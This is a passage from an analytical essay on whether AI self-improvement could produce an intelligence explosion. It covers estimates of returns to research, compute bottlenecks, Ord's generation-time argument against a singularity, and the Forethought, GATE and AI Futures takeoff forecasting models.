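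When they counted all research compute alike, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would allow an acceleration. When they counted the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would rule out an acceleration unless ideas got easier to find. The results differ because the price of a unit of compute fell while the cost of an experiment at the largest scale rose faster than wages.

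Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This amounts to assuming that the number of experiments at the largest scale, on which the second version depends, never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later and very different estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute for experiments in 2024 and only 10% for final training runs. The first result also changed when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute in another way, with σ falling from 2.58 to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold.

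The disagreement is about whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. If researchers can extrapolate from experiments a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. A fixed advantage like this doesn't change the condition for acceleration, but AI that kept getting better at extrapolating would gradually loosen the compute constraint.

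Some evidence suggests that extrapolation is hard. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports University of Chicago research which found that the improvements that help most at large scale also need the most compute to discover and test. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whose results Tadepalli uses, retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a factor of about 2.6, equivalent to 9% a year, didn't depend on models getting larger. If only that 9% remained once compute stopped growing, r would be about 0.1 by Tadepalli's method, and the loop would fizzle.

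This is probably too pessimistic. Companies whose compute grows every year have little reason to look for methods that suit small models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that if compute stopped growing, researchers, human or AI, would look for different improvements. Past data can't show how many they would find.

### Compute that grows with the loop

Compute doesn't have to stay fixed. Forethought assumes that growth in compute produced about half of recent AI progress, so an acceleration based on software alone would first have to make up for the loss of that growth. For now the financial loop keeps adding compute, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months.

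Returns to chip research have also been high. According to Todd, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold. That is nearly five doublings of computing power for every doubling of investment, well above most estimates for AI software. However, the chip loops are slow.

When two loops feed each other, neither has to be self-sustaining on its own. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026) presents a proof, found by ChatGPT, for an economy in which new ideas raise the amount of capital and capital helps produce new ideas. Suppose that 1% more ideas eventually lead to 1.3% more capital, and 1% more capital eventually leads to 0.9% more ideas. One trip around the loop then turns a 1% increase into 1.17%, because 1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17. Growth accelerates without limit whenever this product is above 1, even if one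 of the two numbers is below 1.

Like upkeep in the model of cities, the wear on capital in this economy is proportional to the amount of capital. This doesn't change the condition, because accelerating growth outweighs the wear once the economy is large enough.

### Lossy self-improvement

More compute and more AI researchers help only if they can work together productively. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the standard equation is wrong to imply that enough researchers could make progress as fast as they liked. No number of today's engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, try them and build on the results, and some of those steps have to follow others.

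Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research a given technology lets people or AI do at once. If the ceiling rises as fast as the supply of researchers, an r above 1 still leads to acceleration. If it rises more slowly, the acceleration is weaker, and if it rises too slowly, automation produces faster exponential growth with no acceleration. An r above 1 therefore no longer guarantees an explosion, though an r below 1 still rules one out. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because they can share code and results without years of training. But copies of the same model tend to share biases, so a million of them may explore fewer directions than one would expect from their number.

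Lambert (2026) argues more broadly in *Lossy self-improvement* that friction will prevent a fast takeoff. He accepts that AI is already speeding up research and expects it to become central to building new models. But he thinks a runaway loop needs three things: models that can keep improving themselves, gains that grow from one model to the next, and no loss of efficiency as this continues. He expects friction to undermine all three, so that progress looks "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

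One friction is that AI does best when it has a single number to improve, such as a model's error on a test. A model that scores better isn't always more useful, and the best researchers have to make many improvements work together. Lambert estimates that in the later stages of training, more than 90% of the challenge lies in getting the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without harming the model's other abilities. Another friction is that waste grows as companies apply more AI agents and compute to the same problem. He also cites the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

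Most of this fits the equations above. Waste from adding more agents means a low λ, the complexity brake means a high β, and narrow automation creates weak links. Lambert, as a practitioner, judges these effects to be large. An experiment by METR supports him on one point. AI agents that tried to speed up the training of a small language model found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while human researchers kept finding more. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that adding more AI labour currently does little to strengthen the loop.

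His evidence for the complexity brake is weaker. Allen pointed out that patents per thousand people peaked in the late nineteenth century, but the total number of US patents has kept growing exponentially. Whether progress is "linear" also depends on the measure. Each doubling of software efficiency adds roughly the same number of points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a straight line on that index would mean exponential growth in efficiency. Lambert's forecast may therefore describe steady progress at today's fast pace rather than a stall.

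### The first two premises of the collapse argument

The first premise was that returns in AI research are more than proportional, so that p is above 1. The evidence doesn't settle whether this is true. Estimates of r that ignore the need for experiments are mostly near or somewhat above 1, which would mean a mild acceleration once AI did nearly all the research. Estimates that account for experiments tend to be below 1 if compute stays fixed. A loop that also pays for more compute has a better chance of accelerating, but at the pace of chip production.

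The second premise, that some input is finite, is much safer. When AI labour becomes abundant, compute for large experiments is the input most likely to run short first. Nobody knows whether it would run short before AI far surpassed humans at research, because that depends on σ, and the only direct attempt to measure σ gave two opposite results.

The collapse argument needs both premises, but they conflict. If experiments are hard to replace, a shortage of compute starts to weaken the feedback long before growth becomes extreme. The result is a slowdown rather than a collapse, because nothing in the idea equation can make A fall. If AI labour can easily replace experiments, growth could keep accelerating until it met some other limit, at a speed that left little time to respond. The collapse argument fits this second case better, but it would still need a reason for AI capability to fall.

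## How long one turn of the loop takes

Time might be the first limit. In the equations for automated research, every improvement speeds up research as soon as it is discovered. In practice, a better training method helps only after a company has trained a new model with it and put that model to work. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord finds that, with this delay, capability can't reach infinity by a finite date unless the generation time (how long one turn of the loop takes) shrinks towards zero.

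### When a smooth equation reaches infinity

Ord starts without any delay and writes the growth rule in a more general form, dA/dt = f(A), where f(A) is the speed of growth at level A. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), just as a short stretch of road takes its length divided by the speed of the car. Adding up these times gives the time needed to climb from the starting level A0 to infinity:

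t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A0 to ∞

If this integral is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition, A becomes infinite at t*. The speed f(A) must also stay positive as A grows, or growth would stop before A became infinite.

The table shows how long three different rules take to climb, using natural logarithms and the same unit of time throughout.

| Climb | f(A) = A | f(A) = A log(A) | f(A) = A² |
|---|---|---|---|
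| 10 to 100 | 2.3 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.41 | 0.009 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 2.3 | 0.29 | 0.0009 |
| 10 to infinity | no limit | no limit | 0.1 |

If A grows at a rate of A log(A), its growth keeps speeding up but never reaches a singularity. Starting from 10, A reaches 100 after 0.69 units of time, 10,000 after another 0.69 and 100 million after a third. The number of zeros doubles each time, so A eventually exceeds any exponential.

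Such cases are rare among smooth equations. The roboticist Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that squaring the logarithmic factor brings the singularity back. Ord suggests that the A log(A) rule could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as their number grows, because they learn from one another. But if they duplicated a little work, or ideas got slightly harder to find, growth would no longer follow this rule. He would treat this kind of growth as a footnote if AI really improved smoothly.

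### Why a loop with steps can't reach infinity

Feedback usually advances in steps. If a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the howl builds up in steps about a tenth of a second apart, because the sound takes that long to cross the gap. Those steps are too close together for anyone to notice, and a smooth equation describes them well enough, but the steps in AI development can be months apart.

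Suppose A starts at 1 and each turn of the loop adds A² to it. The values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If a turn takes a year, A passes 3 million after five years. A reaches infinity after one year under the smooth equation dA/dt = A², but the stepped version has only reached 2 by then.

Even if the gains get larger, A is still finite at any given date, because the loop has completed a finite number of turns by then and each has added a finite amount. The same is true if the turns get shorter but never take less than some minimum time, whether a month or a second.

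A singularity therefore requires turns that get shorter without limit. Ord proves that A reaches infinity by a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many turns. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
- A grows without bound as the turns continue.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many turns fit in before any date, so A is still finite on that date. If A has a ceiling, even infinitely many turns can't take it past the ceiling. Now suppose the generation times have a finite total and A has no ceiling. A passes any given level after a finite number of turns, all of which finish before the total time is up, so by then A has exceeded every level.

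The two conditions are independent, and doing extremely well on one can't compensate for narrowly failing the other.

| Time taken by successive turns (years) | Effect of each turn on A | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, ... | adds A² | no |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... | multiplies A by 2^A | no |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... | adds 1 | yes, after 2 years |
| 1/n^1.01 for turn number n | adds 1/n | yes, after about 101 years |
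| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... | adds 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... | no, A levels off |

The second and fourth rows are Ord's examples. Their generation times are nearly the same, differing by only 7% even at the thousandth turn. Yet only the fourth loop reaches infinity, although its gains are tiny and shrinking while the second's are explosive. How fast the turns shorten matters far more for reaching a singularity than how much each turn achieves.

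This is also why a falling doubling time is not enough to produce a singularity. Suppose every turn takes a year, and successive turns multiply A by 2, 4 and 16. The doubling time falls from twelve months to six and then to three, but the generation time stays at one year. Growth is faster than exponential, but A cannot become infinite in a finite time.

### Solomonoff's example with a minimum time

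In the simplified version of Solomonoff's model, computing speed doubles in 2 years, then in 1 year, then in half a year, and so on. Both of Ord's conditions hold, because the times add up to 4 years and every turn doubles the speed.

If no turn can take less than a month, the first five turns go ahead as before, and computing speed is 32 times higher after about 3.9 years. The sixth turn would have taken three weeks, but it now takes a month, and so does every later turn. At year 4, when computing speed becomes infinite in the original model, it has risen only 64-fold. A year later it has risen about 260,000-fold. Growth is still very fast, but it is now exponential, so computing speed never becomes infinite.

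The speed doesn't have to double each time for the original argument to work. Ord credits Moravec with noticing that successive machines could be 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on times as fast as the first. If the first turn takes a year, the turns then take 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on of a year, which adds up to about 20 months. If the speeds are instead 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the total time has no limit.

The original model, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), is a smooth equation. It assumes that the cost of computing halves every four years while people do the research, and every two years once AI adds as much research capacity as the whole community of computer scientists. Solomonoff imagined a time when machines equal to that community would cost $100 million. If people then spent $10 million a year on them, the model would reach infinity in about 11 years. He didn't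 expect a literal infinity, but thought at least a hundredfold growth in those 11 years was very likely.

A fixed delay has the same effect in an otherwise smooth equation. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which the amount of AI research labour depends on how good the software was some months ago, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on how good it is now. The paper proves that any fixed delay prevents a singularity, however high the returns to research r are. If the delay is three months, what exists today already determines the labour available during the next three months. That labour is finite, so progress over those months is finite too, and the same argument applies to each three months after that.

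Growth in their model can still be alarmingly fast. With a three-month delay and an r of about 1.39, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Software a thousand times better than at the start would be a million times better than at the start about six months later, and a trillion times better six months after that. The model has no limits on compute or data, and the proof assumes that no other feedback acts instantly.

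### How short can a turn get?

The loops in AI development differ enormously in length. An AI agent can rewrite the software around a model, such as its instructions and tools, in seconds. Improving the main training process takes months. Ord estimates that developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method used to print the most advanced chips, would take decades.

A three-month training run is only part of a turn. Companies first run experiments at various scales, generate data, test which ideas work and train models that they never release, as Denain and Wu (2026) describe in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. In 2025, the gap between a company's leading models was one to two years, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

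New models now seem to arrive much more often than that. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) counted the main releases of seven AI companies and found that the average gap between them fell from 38 days in 2023 to 14 days in 2025. But this gap is measured across all seven companies, so if each took a year to produce a model and they released them at different times, the average would be 52 days. The figures suggest that releases have become more frequent, but some may only refine an existing model, which is a smaller turn of the loop than training a new one.

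Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It calculates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer would do better to wait for improved chips and methods, and that the trend would reach this limit around 2027. Runs could get shorter if AI sped up software progress, because the methods used in a long run would be out of date by the time it finished.

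Forethought argues that retraining would slow an acceleration but not stop it. A company can use a twofold gain in training efficiency to train a better model in the same time, or an equally good one in half the time. Forethought's central estimate is that software efficiency must double about five times before software research runs twice as fast. A sixth doubling would halve the training time as well, so the acceleration would take only about 20% longer.

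The delay is more serious if AI takes over research suddenly, while training still takes 100 days. In Forethought's rough simulation of this case, retraining extends the time to a singularity from 8 months to 27, or from 1.3 months to 4.6 under the most aggressive assumptions. If the initial training run takes 30 days instead, retraining extends the 8 months to only 16.

These models still have a singularity because they set no minimum training time. Forethought and Ord therefore agree about the mathematics, and how short training can get is an open question. Suppose it can fall from 100 days to 25 but no further. On Forethought's central estimate, software would double twelve times before training reached that limit. Two of those doublings would go toward shortening the runs, and the other ten would make the software about a thousand times more efficient. A minimum training time could rule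 out a singularity and still allow a dramatic acceleration.

There are good reasons to expect a minimum time per turn. Some steps of research have to follow others, as Trammell argued. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system. An agent that keeps rewriting its own instructions may find some gains, but will probably run out of them if the underlying model stays the same. Bigger improvements may also take longer to check. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, lists rising validation costs as a possible constraint and notes that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily make the next one quicker.

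### Four phases of an acceleration

If the generation time has a minimum, Ord thinks an acceleration could go through four phases:

| Phase | Generation time | Growth of capability |
|---|---|---|
| Human-speed exponential | set by human researchers | exponential |
| Acceleration | falling as AI takes over the work | faster than exponential |
| Machine-speed exponential | at its minimum | exponential, with a much shorter doubling time |
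| Plateau | at its minimum | slows as capability nears a ceiling |

The third phase assumes that each turn improves capability by the same proportion. If each turn instead adds a fixed amount, growth becomes linear once the generation time stops falling. If the proportion keeps rising, as in the model by Li and colleagues, growth keeps accelerating even with a constant generation time. A minimum generation time is therefore enough to rule out a singularity, but when the acceleration ends depends on other conditions.

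Ord doesn't find any of this reassuring. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would happen every year. According to Wiblin (2026), who interviewed him in July, Ord thinks self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but he stresses the "probably".

### Does the end of acceleration require a crisis?

The singularity in the model of cities is a deadline for the next major innovation, but a loop with a minimum generation time has no such deadline. Once the smooth equation predicts turns shorter than that minimum, it is no longer a good approximation, and the real process continues past the predicted singularity. Bellina and colleagues got a similar result for evolutionary milestones when they modeled the milestones as arriving one at a time.

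Ord's four phases also show that an acceleration can end without a crash or a reset. Growth stops speeding up because a turn can't get any shorter, and reaching that limit doesn't use up a resource or do any damage. The rule of growth can also stay the same, since it included a minimum turn length from the start.

A defender of the crisis argument could fairly object that real inputs may run out long before any minimum generation time matters. Suppose that in Solomonoff's example every doubling also doubles the use of some resource, and that the world can supply about a thousand times the present amount, which is enough for ten doublings. Those take just under 4 years without a minimum and 4.3 years with a minimum of one month, so the minimum delays the limit by less than four months. If the world could supply only 16 times the present amount, the limit would arrive after four doublings,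 before the minimum had any effect.

The theorem removes one reason to expect a crisis, the approach of infinity, but leaves the physical reasons in place. How much they matter depends on what a doubling consumes. Doubling compute takes roughly twice as many chips of the same kind and more electricity, while doubling software efficiency gets the same work from half the compute, so software progress can continue without more chips or electricity. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* makes the same point about data. Software progress is partly a matter of learning as much from less data, although AI that has surpassed people would have to produce better training data than any they could supply. Forethought expects this to slow an explosion rather than stop it. Even if an input runs out, capability falls only if maintaining it requires a continuing supply.

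Delays can also make a crisis more likely, depending on where they occur. A delay inside the growth loop slows growth, but a delay in whatever should restrain growth causes overshoot, as with the reindeer. If a turn of the loop took a month and a government needed two years to pass a law, the loop would turn 24 times before the law passed.

### Why past data can't show whether growth will blow up

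The blow-up condition depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, but measurements cover only the levels that AI has already reached. A rule that equals A² until A reaches a million, and then grows only in proportion to A, would produce the same data up to that point as a rule that stays at A² and has a singularity. Weak feedback could also become stronger at a level that nobody has seen. An estimate of r above 1 is therefore evidence for an explosion only to the extent that we trust the equation to hold far beyond the data. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. This pattern would not lead to a singularity if it continued, though many people would take it for hyperbolic growth.

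Even detecting an acceleration takes a lot of data. Li and colleagues imagined an ideal observer who sees every improvement as it happens and knows the initial rate of progress and how strong any acceleration would be. The observer has to decide whether improvements are arriving at a constant or an increasing rate, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. In their example, capability initially doubles about every 4.5 months.

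| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time needed | Average time left before the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |

If progress comes in large jumps, the observer detects the acceleration when little time is left to respond. A real observer would do worse, because nobody knows in advance how strong the acceleration is, and for any fixed number of observations, some acceleration is too weak to detect reliably. The test also compares steady growth with only one kind of acceleration, so it couldn't distinguish growth that leads to a singularity from growth that keeps speeding up without reaching one.

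Whether AI progress is "faster than exponential" can also depend on the scale used to measure it. If A goes from 10 to 100, then to 10,000 and 100 million in equal periods, it is growing faster than exponentially, but its logarithm goes from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, which is ordinary exponential growth. A singularity appears on both scales.

That agreement ends if one measure has an upper limit and the other doesn't. For instance, an infinite average time between mistakes corresponds to a reliability of only 100%. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where the 1916 equations contained an infinity that physicists later traced to their choice of coordinates.

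He sees a similar problem with METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. The longest tasks in the test he discusses take people 16 hours. Even if the measured length were infinite, that would mean only that AI had become perfectly reliable at that kind of task. AI might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. Software efficiency could mislead in the same way, since unlimited AI work might not help with problems whose answers nobody has a good way to score.

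Generation time is easier to interpret because it is measured in days. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report how long each turn of the loop takes, both for a model's main training and for the later training that rewards the model for answers a computer can check.

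## How takeoff forecasting models begin and end an acceleration

Past data can't show how growth will behave at levels AI has never reached, so anyone who forecasts a takeoff has to assume a rule for those levels. Researchers have built several detailed takeoff models since 2023. The models differ in what starts an acceleration, but most end it with a smooth approach to a ceiling that the modellers chose in advance.

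### Compute and investment: Davidson's 2023 model and GATE

Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, published a compute-centric model of takeoff in 2023. Its main quantity is effective compute, which is raw compute multiplied by software efficiency. A company can double its effective compute by using twice as many chips or by finding software that needs half as many chips to do the same work.

The model divides AI research, on both software and hardware, into many tasks. It then estimates how much effective compute it takes to train AI that can do 20% of them, and how much for AI that can do them all. As developers move from the first level to the second, AI takes over more of the research, which makes effective compute grow faster. Suppose the second level is 10,000 times the first and effective compute grows tenfold a year. Getting from the first to the second takes four years if AI doesn't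 speed up research, but three if AI doubles the pace of progress after two years.

According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's model with his own settings predicted that in 2040 AI would become able to do almost everything people can. Compute and software then improved faster than he expected, and updating the inputs moves the median prediction to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The model describes how an acceleration begins. It also simulates what happens after full automation, but Davidson doesn't claim that it does this well.

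Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) puts a similar loop inside a whole economy. More effective compute lets AI do more kinds of work, so the economy produces more, and part of the extra output pays for chips and for research. Software efficiency, S, follows this rule:

(dS/dt)/S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

Here, I is spending on software research, φ reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find, λ reflects how much extra spending helps, and θ sets the pace. The equation is Jones's idea equation with dollars in place of researchers, and hardware efficiency follows a rule of the same form. If φ is above zero, efficiency can keep accelerating only if the growth of spending accelerates too, which requires AI to keep raising the economy's output.

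Several constraints end the acceleration in GATE. Hardware and software efficiency approach physical and engineering limits. The cost of compute rises more than proportionally when the world tries to add it quickly, because the chip supply chain takes time to expand. Chips also wear out, and the heat from computers limits how many the planet can run. The AI Futures Project reports that GATE, with median settings, predicts human-level AI in 2034.

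GATE rules out one kind of crash, because the size of the largest training run can never shrink. The model treats it as a running total of the compute developers use for training. The stock of working chips could shrink if investment fell below the rate at which chips wear out. But a single imaginary planner sets investment to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. In the basic version this planner knows the future, so it would never build data centres that turn out to be useless.

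Epoch AI chose a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how the markets for compute and ideas work. This makes the model solvable but leaves out the causes of busts, such as lenders all losing confidence at once. An optional setting makes investors uncertain how much compute automation will require and lets them revise their beliefs as they see results. In that version, disappointing results could reduce investment. According to *GATE*, the expected effect of uncertainty is a more moderate path of investment and automation. That is much milder than the chain of defaults that could follow if companies like CoreWeave failed.

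### A software explosion with a ceiling

Davidson and Thomas Houlden built a narrower model for Forethought, which starts on the day AI can do all AI research. They define this as the ability to replace every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Compute stays fixed from then on, and nobody pauses the work to understand it or check that it is safe. The rule for software is

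dS/dt = a × (L^α × C^(1−α))^λ × S^(1−β)

S is the level of software, L is AI research labour, C is compute for experiments, and a is a constant. L is proportional to S, so better software adds research labour, which improves software further. The median settings are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25. Because α is 0.5, labour and experiments matter equally. With compute fixed, the returns to research r are 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 1.2.

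On its own this rule leads to a singularity, so Davidson and Houlden added a ceiling. Each time software doubles, r falls by the same amount, and it reaches zero at the ceiling. Users of the model have to supply four numbers:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many times faster software improves once AI takes over | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
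| How many times research speed doubles when AI labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

They include a ceiling because no program, however clever, could make a pocket calculator perform like a top expert. The distance to that ceiling is much harder to justify. They suppose that the first AI able to do all AI research will need about 10,000 times as much computation to train as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning, so just matching people would be a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency. They think AI could then surpass the brain, which sees very little data for its size, much of it unrelated to research, and which evolution had to build from slow cells. Adding up rough guesses for each of these handicaps, they allow for a further improvement of between 10,000-fold and 10-billion-fold, though they say this involves "a fair amount of guesswork".

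### One run from start to plateau

In the model, software doubles when it improves research as much as having twice as many AI researchers would, so gains in ability and thinking speed count as well as gains in number. Under the model's median settings, software has recently doubled every 3 months and accounts for half of all AI progress. A year of overall progress is therefore worth eight doublings, and the ceiling is 88 doublings away.

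When AI takes over, progress becomes eight times faster, so the first doubling takes 11 days. Each doubling then takes 2^(0.3 × (1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before.

| Time since AI took over | Doublings so far | r | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11 days |
| 3.3 months | 10 | 1.06 | 9 days |
| 4.7 months | 15 | 1.00 | 9 days |
| 9.4 months | 30 | 0.79 | 12 days |
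| 15 months | 40 | 0.65 | 27 days |
| 2.7 years | 50 | 0.52 | 3.7 months |
| 5.1 years | 55 | 0.45 | 11 months |
| 13.6 years | 60 | 0.38 | 3.8 years |

Most of the speedup comes from the initial jump. Progress then accelerates by only about a third, for less than five months, before slowing. The first year contains 35 doublings, or 4.4 years of AI progress at the old pace, and the second contains 11. After 29 months, software is improving more slowly than it did before AI took over. Growth has almost stopped by the sixtieth doubling, far below the ceiling, because the returns to research have become too low for a fixed amount of compute to sustain it.

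This ending depends heavily on how r declines. With no ceiling, the same settings reach infinity after 11 months. If r instead stayed at 1.2 until software hit the ceiling, all 88 doublings would take ten and a half months, so the first year would bring 11 years of progress instead of 4.4. Forethought acknowledges that its assumption could easily be wrong in either direction, since returns might collapse far from the ceiling or hold up until software is very close to it. Nobody has observed AI software near its limits, so no data can settle the matter.

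Davidson and Houlden estimated probabilities by running the model many times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges above. They also tried a version in which AI takes over research gradually.

| Outcome | Sudden takeover | Gradual takeover |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress within one year | 57% | 59% |
| At least 3 years within four months | 41% | 48% |
| At least 10 years within one year | 18% | 32% |
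| At least 10 years within four months | 12% | 24% |

The gradual version is more explosive partly because it starts earlier, when software is further from the ceiling, which is also why they gave it a higher r. They don't put much faith in the exact figures. They conclude more broadly that progress averaged over a year could easily be three times faster than today and might be ten times faster, but would not be thirty times faster without a major new paradigm.

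### The AI Futures Model

Davidson and Houlden's model treats AI researchers as interchangeable units of labour. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, considers this unnatural. Its own model tracks two skills: coding, which lets a company run experiments faster, and research taste, which means choosing promising directions, picking the right experiments and learning from the results.

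An acceleration in this model has three stages:

1. AI automates coding. The stage ends with an Automated Coder, at which point a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
2. AI catches up in research taste, until it matches the best human researcher and can do all AI research without people.
3. AI improves itself. This stage can end in superintelligence, defined as AI whose lead over the best humans, at nearly all mental work, is twice the lead of the best humans over a typical professional.

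The same equations apply in all three stages, and the milestones mark the points at which a different part of the loop becomes the most important. Once coding is automated, it matters less and less because experiments run short of compute. The outcome then depends on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. If it does, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even with no extra compute.

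In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, though doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations. In the older model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took only about 70% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes three months, five doublings take about 8 months under the old assumption and 22 under the new one. The new model also includes growth in compute, which the old one left out, and this offsets part of the difference.

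The acceleration ends as AI approaches what the modellers call the limits of intelligence, or it stalls earlier until more compute is available. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, used the model to estimate a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year after an Automated Coder, and a 43% chance within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI that designs and builds chips.

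With median settings, the *AI 2027* model predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone, in January 2027, while the new model predicted one in December 2031. About two of those five extra years came from assuming a smaller AI speedup to research before AI could replace human coders. The old model had implicitly assumed that an AI that doubled the speed of research would double the growth of software efficiency forever, with no allowance for ideas getting harder to find. Better estimates of existing parameters, slower projected growth in compute and staff, and the need for experiments each added about a year.

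New evidence then moved the forecasts earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The next update moved them slightly earlier still. It also accounted for the time needed to train a new AI model before a discovery can take effect, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. A third forecaster, Brendan, thought the forecasting model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%.

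Brendan also adjusted the model's takeoffs by hand. He capped their length at two, five or ten years in three quarters of the simulations to allow for automated chip research. He set a minimum length of six months in a quarter of them to allow for slow steps that nobody had thought of. These corrections are sensible, but they show how much of a forecast can come from judgement rather than equations.

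### The dispute over accelerating time horizons

The first version of the model used METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate, to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive. METR had extrapolated the time horizon as a steady exponential. The AI Futures Project argued that it should eventually grow faster, because some future AI will presumably beat people at tasks of every length. That AI's time horizon would be infinite, and an exponential never becomes infinite.

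The forecast depends heavily on whether the doubling time of AI's time horizon stays constant or shrinks. Suppose AI can do 10-hour tasks, the next doubling takes four months, and an Automated Coder needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of work. At a constant doubling time, AI gets there in about 31 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it takes 22 months. Tripling the requirement to three years of work adds another 6 months in the first case but only 3 in the second. With Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, switching from shrinking doubling times to a constant one delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034.

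The argument from infinity implies that the curve must bend upwards at some point, but not necessarily before AI can replace human coders.

Kokotajlo prefers an accelerating trend on theoretical grounds, but he was inclined not to count the faster growth in time horizons since 2024 as evidence for it. Progress on other benchmarks sped up at the same time, although there is no reason to expect those to become infinite. He thought the faster growth was more likely due to companies using far more compute for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Companies can't keep increasing reinforcement learning's share of total compute at that pace, so he expected growth to slow down again.

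The trend had not slowed by the first update of 2026. New models from three companies kept up the fast pace, and the forecasters shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5. This counts against an early slowdown, but growth with a constant doubling time is still exponential, however fast it is. Kokotajlo had found that an ordinary exponential with a doubling time of about 4 months produced an Automated Coder in 2030 when his other settings were unchanged, so most of the gap between the two views came from the recent pace and not from the shape of the curve.

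*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes the opposite assumption, that compute for experiments is the only input to better algorithms. Under this assumption, extra AI labour adds nothing, a software-only singularity is impossible, and time horizons grow more slowly if compute does. Past data also fit this view, because compute and time horizons have grown at nearly the same rate. The paper defends the assumption as plausible and convenient, not as proven.

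Better measurements may not come in time, because longer tasks cost far more to create and METR also has to pay skilled people to complete them for comparison. Kokotajlo worried that METR might have to give up by 2027, just when it would matter most to know whether the curve was bending upwards.

The AI Futures Project now gives time horizons less weight, partly because nobody knows which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would. It prefers to measure coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that the excess over 1 doubles every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months. If uplift is now only 1.2, the same calculation gives 33 months.

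A reader of the update objected that however much AI speeds up the job, that doesn't show it could do the job alone. If people remain essential for even a small part of the work, a company that fires them gets nothing done. The full model avoids this problem by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, since the forecasters find it unrealistic that humans would always be better at some of them. That is plausible in the long run, but the date when AI can do the whole job depends on how long the last few tasks take to automate.

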